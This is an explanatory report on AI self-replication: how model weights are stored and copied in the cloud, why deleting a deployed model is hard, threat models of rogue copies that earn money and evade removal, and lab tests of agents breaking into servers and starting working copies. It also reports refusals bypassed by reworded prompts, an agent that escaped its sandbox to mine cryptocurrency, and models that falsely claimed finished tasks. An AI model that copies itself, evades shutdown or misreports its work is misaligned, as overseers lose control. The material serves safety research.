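# Self-Copying of AI Model Weights Across Rented Cloud Servers and the Difficulty of Deleting a Deployed Model

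## What a deployed model consists of and what withdrawing it means

Self-copying occurs when an AI agent copies the files of its own model to another machine and starts a working copy there. An agent here is a language model together with software that lets it run commands and pursue a task on a computer. The working copy, called a replica, runs on its own computing resources and can keep answering requests after the original stops. Self-copying makes a model harder to withdraw, because whoever is responsible for it must find every copy or make every copy useless. Much of this difficulty exists even without self-copying, because companies routinely make many copies of their models and some developers publish the files for anyone to download.

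### The parts of a working copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and install a model on it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests, which required weights and a program to run them. To continue working as an agent, the copy also needed a harness and a prompt.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, usually billions of them. They do nothing by themselves, but together with the model's code they determine what it outputs. On a disk they are ordinary files, and any program that can read them can copy them.

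An inference server is a program that loads the weights into the memory of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the arithmetic) and uses them to generate text in response to the text it receives. Air and colleagues used vLLM, a free program that serves many different models and starts with a single command.

The harness is the software that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. The open-weight models in these tests used Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, two general-purpose, open-source harnesses. The prompt is the text that sets the task, and without one a replica would only answer requests. In the longest test, each replica received a copy of the original prompt along with the files, so it continued the same task.

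Only the weights are hard to replace. Anyone can download vLLM and the two harnesses, and a prompt is a short text. In its study of how to secure models, the American research institute RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work because they require large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

Their size follows from a simple formula, which Weinmeister (2025), in *Scalable AI starts with storage*, gives for Google's cloud customers:

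size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and using more bytes per parameter records each number more precisely. Model files commonly use two bytes (16 bits). Quantisation rounds each number to a coarser value, which reduces this to one byte or half a byte. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter and 27 GB at one. A model with 122 billion takes up 244 GB at two bytes and 122 GB at one. The table shows these sizes alongside the hardware listed in two guides from the vLLM project, *Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B* and *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*. Both models come from the Chinese Qwen family and appear in the tests by Air and colleagues. The H100 and H200 are data-centre GPUs; an H100 has 80 GB of memory.

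| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights by the formula | Hardware listed by vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 54 GB | one H200 or two H100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 27 GB | one GPU with 40 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | one GPU with 24 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 244 GB | four H200 or eight H100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 1 | 122 GB | two H200 or four H100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.5 | 61 GB | one GPU with 80 GB |

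The hardware has more memory than the weights need, partly because the server also keeps intermediate results for every conversation there. Less memory can be enough. Air and colleagues ran the 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s and report a transfer of about 119 GB, or close to one byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would not have fit in the two cards' combined 160 GB.

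The formula gives an estimate, since makers of quantised versions often leave some layers at higher precision. NVIDIA's four-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model is about 22 GB, compared with 13.5 GB in the table. These files are still small for a data centre, and a capable model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a memory stick.

### From the training run to the serving machine

A cloud account lets a customer rent machines and storage, pay for them and control who may use them. A region is a geographical area where the provider runs data centres. It contains several zones, which are separate locations with their own machines and disks. A snapshot is a copy of a disk as it was at one moment, from which a customer can create new disks. An access permission is a rule that lets a particular person or program read, change or delete a particular thing.

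Suppose a developer has trained a 122 GB model and wants to offer it to the public. During training, the software regularly saves the weights to files called checkpoints. The developer picks one and uploads it to object storage, a service that keeps named files in containers called buckets and delivers them over the network. Weinmeister recommends using such a bucket as the central, versioned store for every model, with separate areas for development and production. He also recommends narrow permissions, so that the program that puts models into production has read-only access to the production bucket.

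Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* describes a procedure in which an operator copies the weights from the bucket onto a disk, takes a snapshot of the disk, and creates a new disk from the snapshot in each zone where the model will run. Up to 2,500 machines can read one of these disks at the same time. Google's software can also clone the disks across zones automatically. Other operators store a copy on the local disk of each serving machine, or build the weights into the container image, the package that holds the serving program. The inference server on each machine then reads the weights into GPU memory, and the model can start answering requests.

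So many copies exist mostly because downloading a model is slow. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) calculates that fetching a 130 GB checkpoint from object storage takes at least 26 seconds over a fast network that carries 5 GB per second. *PipeBoost* (2025) puts the delay at more than 60 seconds when the remote storage is slow. A model that is already running produces a token (a word or piece of a word) in less than a tenth of a second, so users notice the wait for a download. Fu and colleagues therefore built a system that keeps checkpoints on the GPU servers' solid-state disks and in their main memory. A server with eight GPUs can hold up to 64 TB on its fastest disks, enough for about five hundred copies of a 130 GB model.

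Demand increases the number of copies, because one machine can serve only so many users. Weinmeister describes up to thousands of GPUs loading the same weights at once.

Suppose the developer uses Google's procedure to serve the model from ten machines in two zones. There are then six stored copies of the weights: one in the training cluster's checkpoint store, one in the bucket, one on the disk that the operator filled first, one in the snapshot, and one on the disk in each zone. Ten more copies are in GPU memory. This is a modest service with no backups, test systems or second region.

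Weinmeister argues that a central bucket prevents "model sprawl" because several services can read the same file without duplicating it. That is true of copies people make deliberately, but he also advises operators to turn on a cache, which automatically copies recently read data to fast disks near the GPUs. Deleting one copy also leaves the others in place. In Google's procedure, the disk and the snapshot have separate deletion settings, and anyone with permission to use the snapshot can recreate the disk.

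Another company holds some of the copies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service that offers customers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in an account set up for that developer. The Bedrock team owns these accounts, one per developer in each region, and the developers have no access to them. This protects customers by keeping developers from reading their prompts, but it also means that a developer who wants its model removed from Bedrock has to ask AWS to do it. Bedrock's customers can make copies too. A model that a customer has adapted exists at first in only one region and one account, and AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains how to copy it to others.

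### Open and closed weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an API (application programming interface), a network address where a customer's program sends text and gets text back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos compares an open-weight model to a helper that people can take home, whereas closed models "run somewhere else".

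More than one company can hold the weights of a closed model. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft. The labels "open" and "closed" also don't always separate one product from another, because a company can build a closed product on an open base model, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out.

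This difference determines what an agent can copy. Suppose an agent uses a closed model and its harness runs on a rented server. At every step, the harness sends the conversation so far to the developer's API, a machine in a data centre elsewhere computes the reply, and the harness runs any command in the reply on the rented server. The command can list and copy every file there, but the model's weights are not among them, because only text has crossed the network.

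Air and colleagues had to work around this when they tested Claude and GPT models. They put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the agent's machine and had the agent install them on the target. Claude's successes in that test are evidence that it can install a model on a server it has broken into, but Claude did not copy its own weights.

A network boundary and a set of access permissions keep a closed model from reaching its own weights, but both can fail. A developer may use its own model as a programming agent inside the network where the weights are stored, which leaves only the permissions to protect them. An agent might also break in or find an exposed password. Moving weights out of their owner's systems without permission is called exfiltration.

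An agent that uses an open-weight model can often obtain the weights much more easily. In the tests with Qwen models, the inference server and the harness ran on the same machine, so the agent could read the weights from disk and send them elsewhere with an ordinary copying command. In some runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face, a public website for model files, and downloaded the weights from there. An agent that reaches an open-weight model through a hosting company's API could do the same, without access to the disk that holds the weights.

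### Switching off, retiring, withdrawing, deleting

People speak of "shutting down" a model when they mean acts that leave very different things behind.

Switching off a service stops the inference servers and clears the weights from GPU memory, but the weights remain wherever else they are stored, so the operator can restart quickly. Fu and colleagues measured 84 seconds to load a 70-billion-parameter model from a server's own disks into eight GPUs with standard software. Guidance on risk management tends to require only that the service can be switched off. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adopts a US government framework's requirement for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not behave as intended, which an operator can meet without deleting any files.

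Retiring a model ends public access to it, permanently or temporarily, but its weights may stay in storage. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's policy is to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer can redeploy a retired model from stored weights, but the weights can also be stolen. *On model weight preservation*, a critique of the policy, argues that this risk could make it reckless to keep the weights of a model that was shut down as dangerous.

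Withdrawal goes further and ends all use of a model, including use by third parties. For a closed model, this mostly requires the developer and its cloud partners to stop their servers and keep the stored copies inaccessible, provided that no one else has obtained the weights. For an open-weight model, the developer can do very little beyond removing its own download page. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, states that models, once released, "cannot be recalled".

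People who have the files also modify them and publish the results. NVIDIA offers a four-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. According to CBS News, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests, returns more than 8,000 entries. A search for exact duplicates of the original files would miss these modified versions because their bytes are different.

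Deletion makes the weights unrecoverable everywhere they are stored, either by overwriting them or by cryptographic erase, which destroys every copy of the key that decrypts them. It is the only one of these acts that can't be reversed without training the model again. A model that has been withdrawn but not deleted can still exist, for instance on a disk in a safe, and could be run again.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of some of the training data from a model. The developer keeps the model, so unlearning is different from deletion. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, restates the classical definition, under which unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained afresh on all the data except the part to be forgotten. The paper's example is a model trained on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right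 to use. If a model trained without that material would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too. Teaching it to decline certain questions does not meet the definition.

Machine unlearning became attractive to policymakers from about 2016 as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten" without scrapping whole models. It is hard to carry out because, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains, no one can cleanly locate a given piece of information among a model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. The difficulty in deleting a whole model is finding all the files, not searching inside the weights. Unlearning adds to those files, since it produces a new set of weights while the old set stays in the bucket, the snapshot and the caches until someone deletes it.

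## Arguments about how copies could persist on rented servers

Copying a model's files to a rented server takes minutes or hours, but keeping the copy running for months takes money, an account in somebody's name, and a way to withstand attempts to remove it. Most of the disagreement about self-copying is about how hard these would be for an AI agent to get.

### From autonomous replication to rogue replication

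The idea goes back to work in 2023 by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the research organisation METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called it "autonomous replication and adaptation" and defined it by four abilities: making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turning money or other resources into more computing power; installing its own weights and harness on new machines and improving itself; and recognising when a strategy is failing and trying another.

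Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone else had leaked or stolen the weights. The weights of an open-weight model are already publicly available.

One argument for worrying about replication is that it makes a system's dangers hard to bound. A developer can test what one instance does in an afternoon, but if the system can spread, the developer has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, including buying faster hardware, fine-tuning themselves or training successors. Even crude activities such as blackmail could do a lot of harm at that scale.

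METR returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The four abilities from 2023 do not include evading shutdown, although adapting to failure would help an agent do so.

Together, these ideas describe the steps by which a copy could persist on a rented server. The agent obtains weights that it can run. It earns or takes money, opens an account with a provider and rents a machine with GPUs. It installs the weights, an inference server and a harness on that machine. Then it has to keep the replica running while the provider, the developer or the police try to stop it, and earn enough to start more replicas.

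Views on the hardest step have changed as models have improved. In 2023, agents often failed even to register with an email provider, so Kinniment and colleagues gave them working accounts for most tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that agents still fall short at passing identity checks, maintaining lasting deployments and getting past realistic security. Air and colleagues, whose agents broke into servers instead of renting them, think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

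Air and colleagues also distinguish chains that a person starts by deliberately launching a self-copying agent from chains that an agent starts on its own initiative. An agent acting alone faces more obstacles, particularly if it runs on a closed frontier model. It would then have to extract or recreate its weights and find enough hardware to run a very large model. Air and colleagues suggest that it could instead switch to a smaller model or train one on its own outputs. The substitute might carry on the task, but it would not be a copy of the original model.

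### Removing every copy

Suppose that n replicas are running and that investigators find and shut down each one with probability p. Suppose also that finding one replica has no bearing on finding the others. Then:

probability of removing every copy = pⁿ

If investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each of 20 copies, their chance of removing all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They remove 19 copies on average, but at least one survives 64% of the time. To have a 95% chance of removing all 20, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

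This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all 20 copies run under one cloud account, and the provider closes the whole account once it finds any of them, there is only one thing to find and the chance of complete removal rises to 95%. With five copies in each of four accounts, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A shared payment card or provider can link copies in the same way.

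Shared features can also protect the copies. If all of them use the same disguise and investigators don't recognise it, every copy survives. This happens 5% of the time in the example with a single account, but if each copy were detected independently, the chance that investigators miss all 20 would be practically zero.

The more real copies vary, the more closely they would resemble the independent case. In the tests by Air and colleagues, replicas ended up with different directories, startup scripts and configuration formats, so a search for one setup would have missed some of them. One chain of copies also ran across three providers, so no single provider could have shut down every machine in the chain.

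The formula is also limited because it describes only a single sweep. A surviving copy can make new ones before the next sweep begins, so speed matters as well as thoroughness.

### Growth against removal

Let b be the rate at which each copy produces new copies, and d the rate at which copies are removed, both per day. If the two rates stay constant, the number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

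The population grows if b is greater than d and shrinks if b is smaller. Equivalently, it grows if the copies, without interference, would double in less time than defenders take to remove half of them.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a doubling time of "days" for copies on cheap household devices. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies doubled every three days, for example, and defenders removed half of them every ten days, the population would still double about every 4.3 days. If defenders removed half every two days, the population would halve about every six days.

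Air and colleagues compare those ten days with the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could respond by hand. That comparison overstates the growth rate b, which also depends on how often an agent fails and how long it needs to find its next machine, because these tests gave the agent the name of its target.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, a simulator from Palisade Research, the group that ran the tests, combines the measured times and success rates, assumes an unlimited supply of targets and produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours. If it starts from one copy, the number doubles roughly every 53 minutes. Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit. With a finite supply of machines, b falls as the easy ones run out, and growth stops when b reaches d.

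The removal rate can change too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies which evade detection or make money more efficiently will displace the others, so the population would become harder to remove over time. This requires copies to differ in ways they pass on, such as fine-tuned weights, a modified harness or a rewritten prompt. Selection would have little effect on copies with identical weights and prompts. Shutting down servers still works if defenders do it quickly enough and miss few enough copies, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far in claiming that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. But defenders have to keep shutting down servers across many companies and countries, which is difficult.

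### What a replica costs to run

In May 2026 Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5–8 an hour, enough to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, at $1–2 an hour. An average month has 730 hours, which gives the following bills for replicas that never stop:

| Model | Hardware | One replica per month | Twenty replicas per month |
|---|---|---|---|
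| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | $730–1,460 | $14,600–29,200 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | $3,650–5,840 | $73,000–116,800 |

Any separate charges for storage or data transfer would add to this cost, and the most capable models may need far more hardware. Still, one replica of the smaller model costs about as much as renting a flat, so many people could afford one and a criminal group could afford twenty.

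An agent without a sponsor would have to earn its own rent. Suppose each replica costs r a month in rent, earns w a month, and spends all of its income on rent for itself and for new replicas. The number of replicas is then multiplied by w/r every month, so it grows only if a replica earns more than its rent. If providers close half of the accounts before the replicas on them have earned anything, each remaining replica must earn twice its rent to keep the number constant, which is $1,460–2,920 a month for the smaller model.

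A rogue copy doing honest work may earn little more than its server rent. Anyone can rent the same GPU and run the same open-weight model, so competition should push the price of the model's work towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy would also have to pay to stay hidden. Fraud and theft are therefore more plausible sources of profit, but they are also the activities most likely to get its account closed.

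An agent, or a person helping it, could also leave a replica's weights on a disk and start the inference server only occasionally. This saves most of the rent and gives investigators less activity to notice, but the replica earns no money and makes no new copies while it is dormant.

### Payment, identity and steady hardware

Money alone may not be enough to rent a server. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that online services already require accounts so that they can hold users responsible, and that authenticated payment ties users more closely to their identities. It expects these checks to stay and perhaps become stricter as agents spread. The paper is about people who misuse agents, and it argues that they gain no anonymity unless they go to the extra trouble of setting up accounts that disguise who they are. An agent with nobody behind it is in a worse position because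 it has no legal identity to present.

Early tests gave this objection some support. Playtech's Romanian news article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that models in RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), could start cloud resources but had trouble with identity checks and stable installations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes models that are good at navigating providers' interfaces but poor at keeping access to a machine.

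Cryptocurrency answers part of the objection. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Kinniment and colleagues had already included setting up a Bitcoin wallet among the twelve tasks they gave their agents. But an agent would also need coins in the wallet and a provider that accepts them without asking who is paying. It could mine the coins, which is most attractive when someone else pays for the computer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

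A model that takes over computers instead of renting them avoids both the bill and the identity check. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which runs open-weight models on the computers it has taken over, so the owners pay for the electricity and hardware. Zhou and Freeman ask whether such a worm would need data-centre GPUs. They tested small models on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, and Playtech reports that the team spread one model across 15 cheap TV boxes, where it ran slowly.

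No cloud provider could switch off copies of that kind, but they are still only a prospect. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests that left out some security steps. The prediction that small models would match this by the end of 2026 assumes that they keep improving at their historical rate.

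Stolen hardware is also less dependable than rented hardware, because its owner can unplug it, reinstall its software or notice that it has become slow. An agent that steals machines avoids paying for them but must constantly replace the ones it loses, so its persistence again depends on b and d.

The easiest way past an identity check is to have someone with a valid card and passport open the account, rent the GPUs and leave an agent in charge of them. Air and colleagues think that state-aligned groups and criminals would have reasons to do this, such as espionage and evading sanctions. Outside experts quoted by Live Science worry more about people using such agents than about AI acting alone. In this case the check doesn't keep the replica off the server, but it can give investigators a name if the documents were genuine.

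The payment objection is strong against an agent that tries to rent servers openly and alone. It is much weaker against an agent with a human sponsor, and it hardly applies to one that breaks into machines.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a variant that needs no GPU. Agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw are defined by text files totalling around 50 KB, less than a millionth of the size of the weights that Air and colleagues transferred. An agent could copy just these files to an ordinary cheap server and start a second agent there, which would call the same model over the network. The copy would need continued access to that model, so if only one company offers it, the company can cut off every copy it recognises.

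### The developer's own servers

A copy would face none of these obstacles inside an AI developer's own network, where the GPUs are already paid for, the software for running models is already installed, and there are no identity checks. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian-language report on a TechCrunch article, cites Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models.

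A closed model's weights are also already inside that network, where one more inference server would not stand out among the many that the company runs on purpose.

Whether anything close to this has happened is disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later said that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to those agents (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the same incident to distinguish kinds of rogue behaviour. He counts breaking in and breaking out as having already occurred, but treats full escape and "insider infiltration" as still hypothetical. Even Russell's description is of agents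 taking over computing resources, which is different from copying weights and using them to start an unauthorised replica.

A developer's network may be the most likely place for unauthorised copies to start, but it should also be one of the easier places to remove them. One organisation owns all the machines and can turn them off without a court order or a foreign provider's cooperation. In the removal formula, this shared owner lowers the copies' chance of survival. The developer loses this advantage if it doesn't know the copies exist, or if an agent uses its position inside the network to set up replicas elsewhere.

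### Replication in developers' safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both once treated autonomous replication as a capability that should trigger safeguards. Air and colleagues trace how that changed. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, listed replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, reclassified it as a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2025, similarly moved replication from a "tracked" category to a research category. OpenAI can still study the capability, but a model's score on it no longer determines whether the company may release the model.

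One can reasonably argue for giving replication less weight. A copy does harm through what it does once it is running, such as breaking into computers, and a policy can set thresholds for those abilities directly. One company's threshold also doesn't restrict another company's open-weight models.

The reasoning of Kinniment and colleagues is still an argument against dropping replication as a trigger. Thresholds for particular abilities rely on tests of a model under its developer's control, and those tests are less informative about a large population of copies that can pool money, modify themselves and run for years. A developer that drops the trigger also gives up its advance commitment to act when a model reaches it. AISI has kept testing for replication, which it regards as a precursor to systems evading human control.

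## Laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves

In 2023, agents failed most steps of self-copying. By May 2026, an agent given a single instruction had started a chain of three working copies on machines in different countries. How much this proves depends on how much of the work the researchers had done beforehand. In all of these tests, people provided the receiving machines, so no agent had to pay for a real server with money it had earned.

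### Copying with access already granted

Kinniment and colleagues gave their twelve tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on a few others.

In late 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, claimed a much stronger result. The researchers tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in a harness with tools and a planning step. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. When a file was missing or another program got in the way, the agents repaired the problem, stopped the program or restarted the system.

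This task was much narrower than replication as Kinniment and colleagues defined it. The agents already had access to the machine on which the copy had to run, so they needed no money, account or stolen password. They only had to copy files and start a program, which took roughly thirty steps. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen.

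The Fudan paper contrasts its results with those of OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their own models. Both findings can be right, because a model that can copy itself on a machine it already controls may still be unable to obtain another one.

A March 2025 follow-up from the same university found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. One was Qwen2.5-32B, which is less than half the size of the models in the first study. Air and colleagues give its success rate as 70% and stress that the researchers had again given the agent direct access to the target.

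*SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter benchmark, which counts a model as self-replicating only if its copies run, persist and can appear in different computing environments. A model that only copied itself to another folder would not qualify, nor would one whose copy stopped at the next restart.

### Testing the steps separately

A replica on a rented server also needs a customer account and a way to stay online. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it there. It has 20 task families, but AISI's announcement lists the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

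In one family of tasks, the agent had to open an Amazon Web Services account and complete the confirmation steps by email and text message. In another, it had to move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption. In a third, it had to install a copy of itself on a network of machines so that the copy could do the same.

AISI simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors where it could. This kept the tests safe, but no fraud department reviewed the simulated sign-ups. A success therefore shows that the model can complete a provider's forms, but not that a real provider would have accepted it as a customer.

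The seven models in the first round did best at this kind of work. They navigated providers' websites, started machines of the right size and handled cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Many tried to draw the card with simple graphics software, but the results were unconvincing. AISI expected this barrier to weaken quickly because better image generators came out soon after the test. The models also struggled to set up copies that kept running and to get weights past more realistic defences.

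The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These scores are easy to misread, because AISI used a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model reaches the 50% mark over ten attempts if its chance of success on each attempt, p, is 6.7%. Ten attempts may be realistic for a task such as filling in a form, where a failure has no consequences, but they are less realistic where a failure alerts someone or gets an account closed. An agent that had only one attempt at each of two consecutive tasks, with a 6.7% chance of success on each, would complete both less than once in 200 tries.

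But some of the models' behaviour lowered their scores. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task after doing nothing, refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. Others stopped early despite instructions to continue. Such runs are weak evidence of what a model could do if it tried.

UK AISI concludes that a model unable to do the component tasks probably can't replicate, and that a developer can use this as part of an argument that the model is safe. Success on every component task would not prove that a model can replicate, since it would still have to combine the tasks.

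The safety argument has since become harder to make, because developers can no longer point to models' general incompetence at self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts success on its self-replication tests at under 5% in 2023 and over 60% in 2025. The same report still found models poor at keeping access to a machine, and average success can rise a long way even if models still fail at one necessary step.

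### Breaking in, copying and starting again

Air and colleagues combined several of these steps in one test, which required an agent to break into a server and start a working copy there. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, prompts and targets.

The researchers set up much of what the agent needed. They rented machines with suitable GPUs and enough disk space, and wrote the websites that gave the agent a way in. They put one fairly simple weakness in each website, with no defences behind it, and stored login details for the whole server where a successful intruder would find them. In the prompt, they named the target and told the agent to break in and copy the model. The agent had to find the weakness, work out how to use it, and decide for itself how to move the files and start the server.

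Air and colleagues recorded eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The table shows the number of runs that reached each, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| 1. Found the website | 45 | 48 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
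| 2. Obtained login details | 34 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| 3. Logged in to the server | 31 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| 4. Gained administrator rights | 30 | 28 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| 5. Found the model files | 12 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| 6. Copied the weights | 9 | 27 | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| 7. Started an inference server | 9 | 16 | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| 8. The new copy answered | 9 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got into the target in every run but usually failed to move the weights. Later Claude models improved at moving the weights and getting a server running. Opus 4.5, released six months after Opus 4, moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and launched a server in 26, but only six of those servers responded. Opus 4.6, released less than a year after Opus 4, got a response in 29 of 36 runs.

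This second half is also the part that matters for rented servers, since a customer who rents a machine already has administrator rights. In the runs where the agent had gained those rights, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 35 (83%), Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57%) and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 9 of 30 (30%). A renter might do better than the last figure suggests, because the Qwen models used one agent to break in and a second, with a fresh memory, to do the copying. In 15 of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 30 runs, the first agent never managed to launch the second, a handover that a renter would not need. The second agent succeeded in 9 of the 15 runs where it was launched.

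Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or to the agent running out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. They do not consider these limits of capability. An agent that runs out of context has still failed, but a better harness might prevent this, and they did not tune theirs for any particular model.

### Refusals and success rates

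The models often refused, usually because they recognised the task as unauthorised access. Success rates therefore depend on whether refusals count as failures.

| Model | Copies that answered, excluding refusals | Copies that answered, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
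| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The choice cuts GPT-5.4's result by more than half. The lower figure better reflects what happened when the researchers simply asked, but it depends on how they worded the request. They used 22 versions of the prompt for the Qwen models, some presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation, and found that such changes could get past a refusal. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third, so the refusal rate reflects the set-up at least as much as the model.

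The higher figure is more useful for open-weight models, because their owners can train the refusals away. It is also more relevant to a model that copies itself without being asked, since there is no request to refuse.

Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of the runs they accepted, but the evidence for this is thin. The confidence intervals are about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and 22% to 47% for Qwen, so either model could be well ahead. The tests also differed. GPT-5.4 worked alone, with a different harness, and had to install the 119 GB Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, while Qwen3.6-27B had a second agent to help and moved its own, much smaller files to a machine with one GPU.

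The same caution applies to the 81% for Opus 4.6 because it, like every other closed model in the test, was installing Qwen's weights rather than its own.

### A chain of copies

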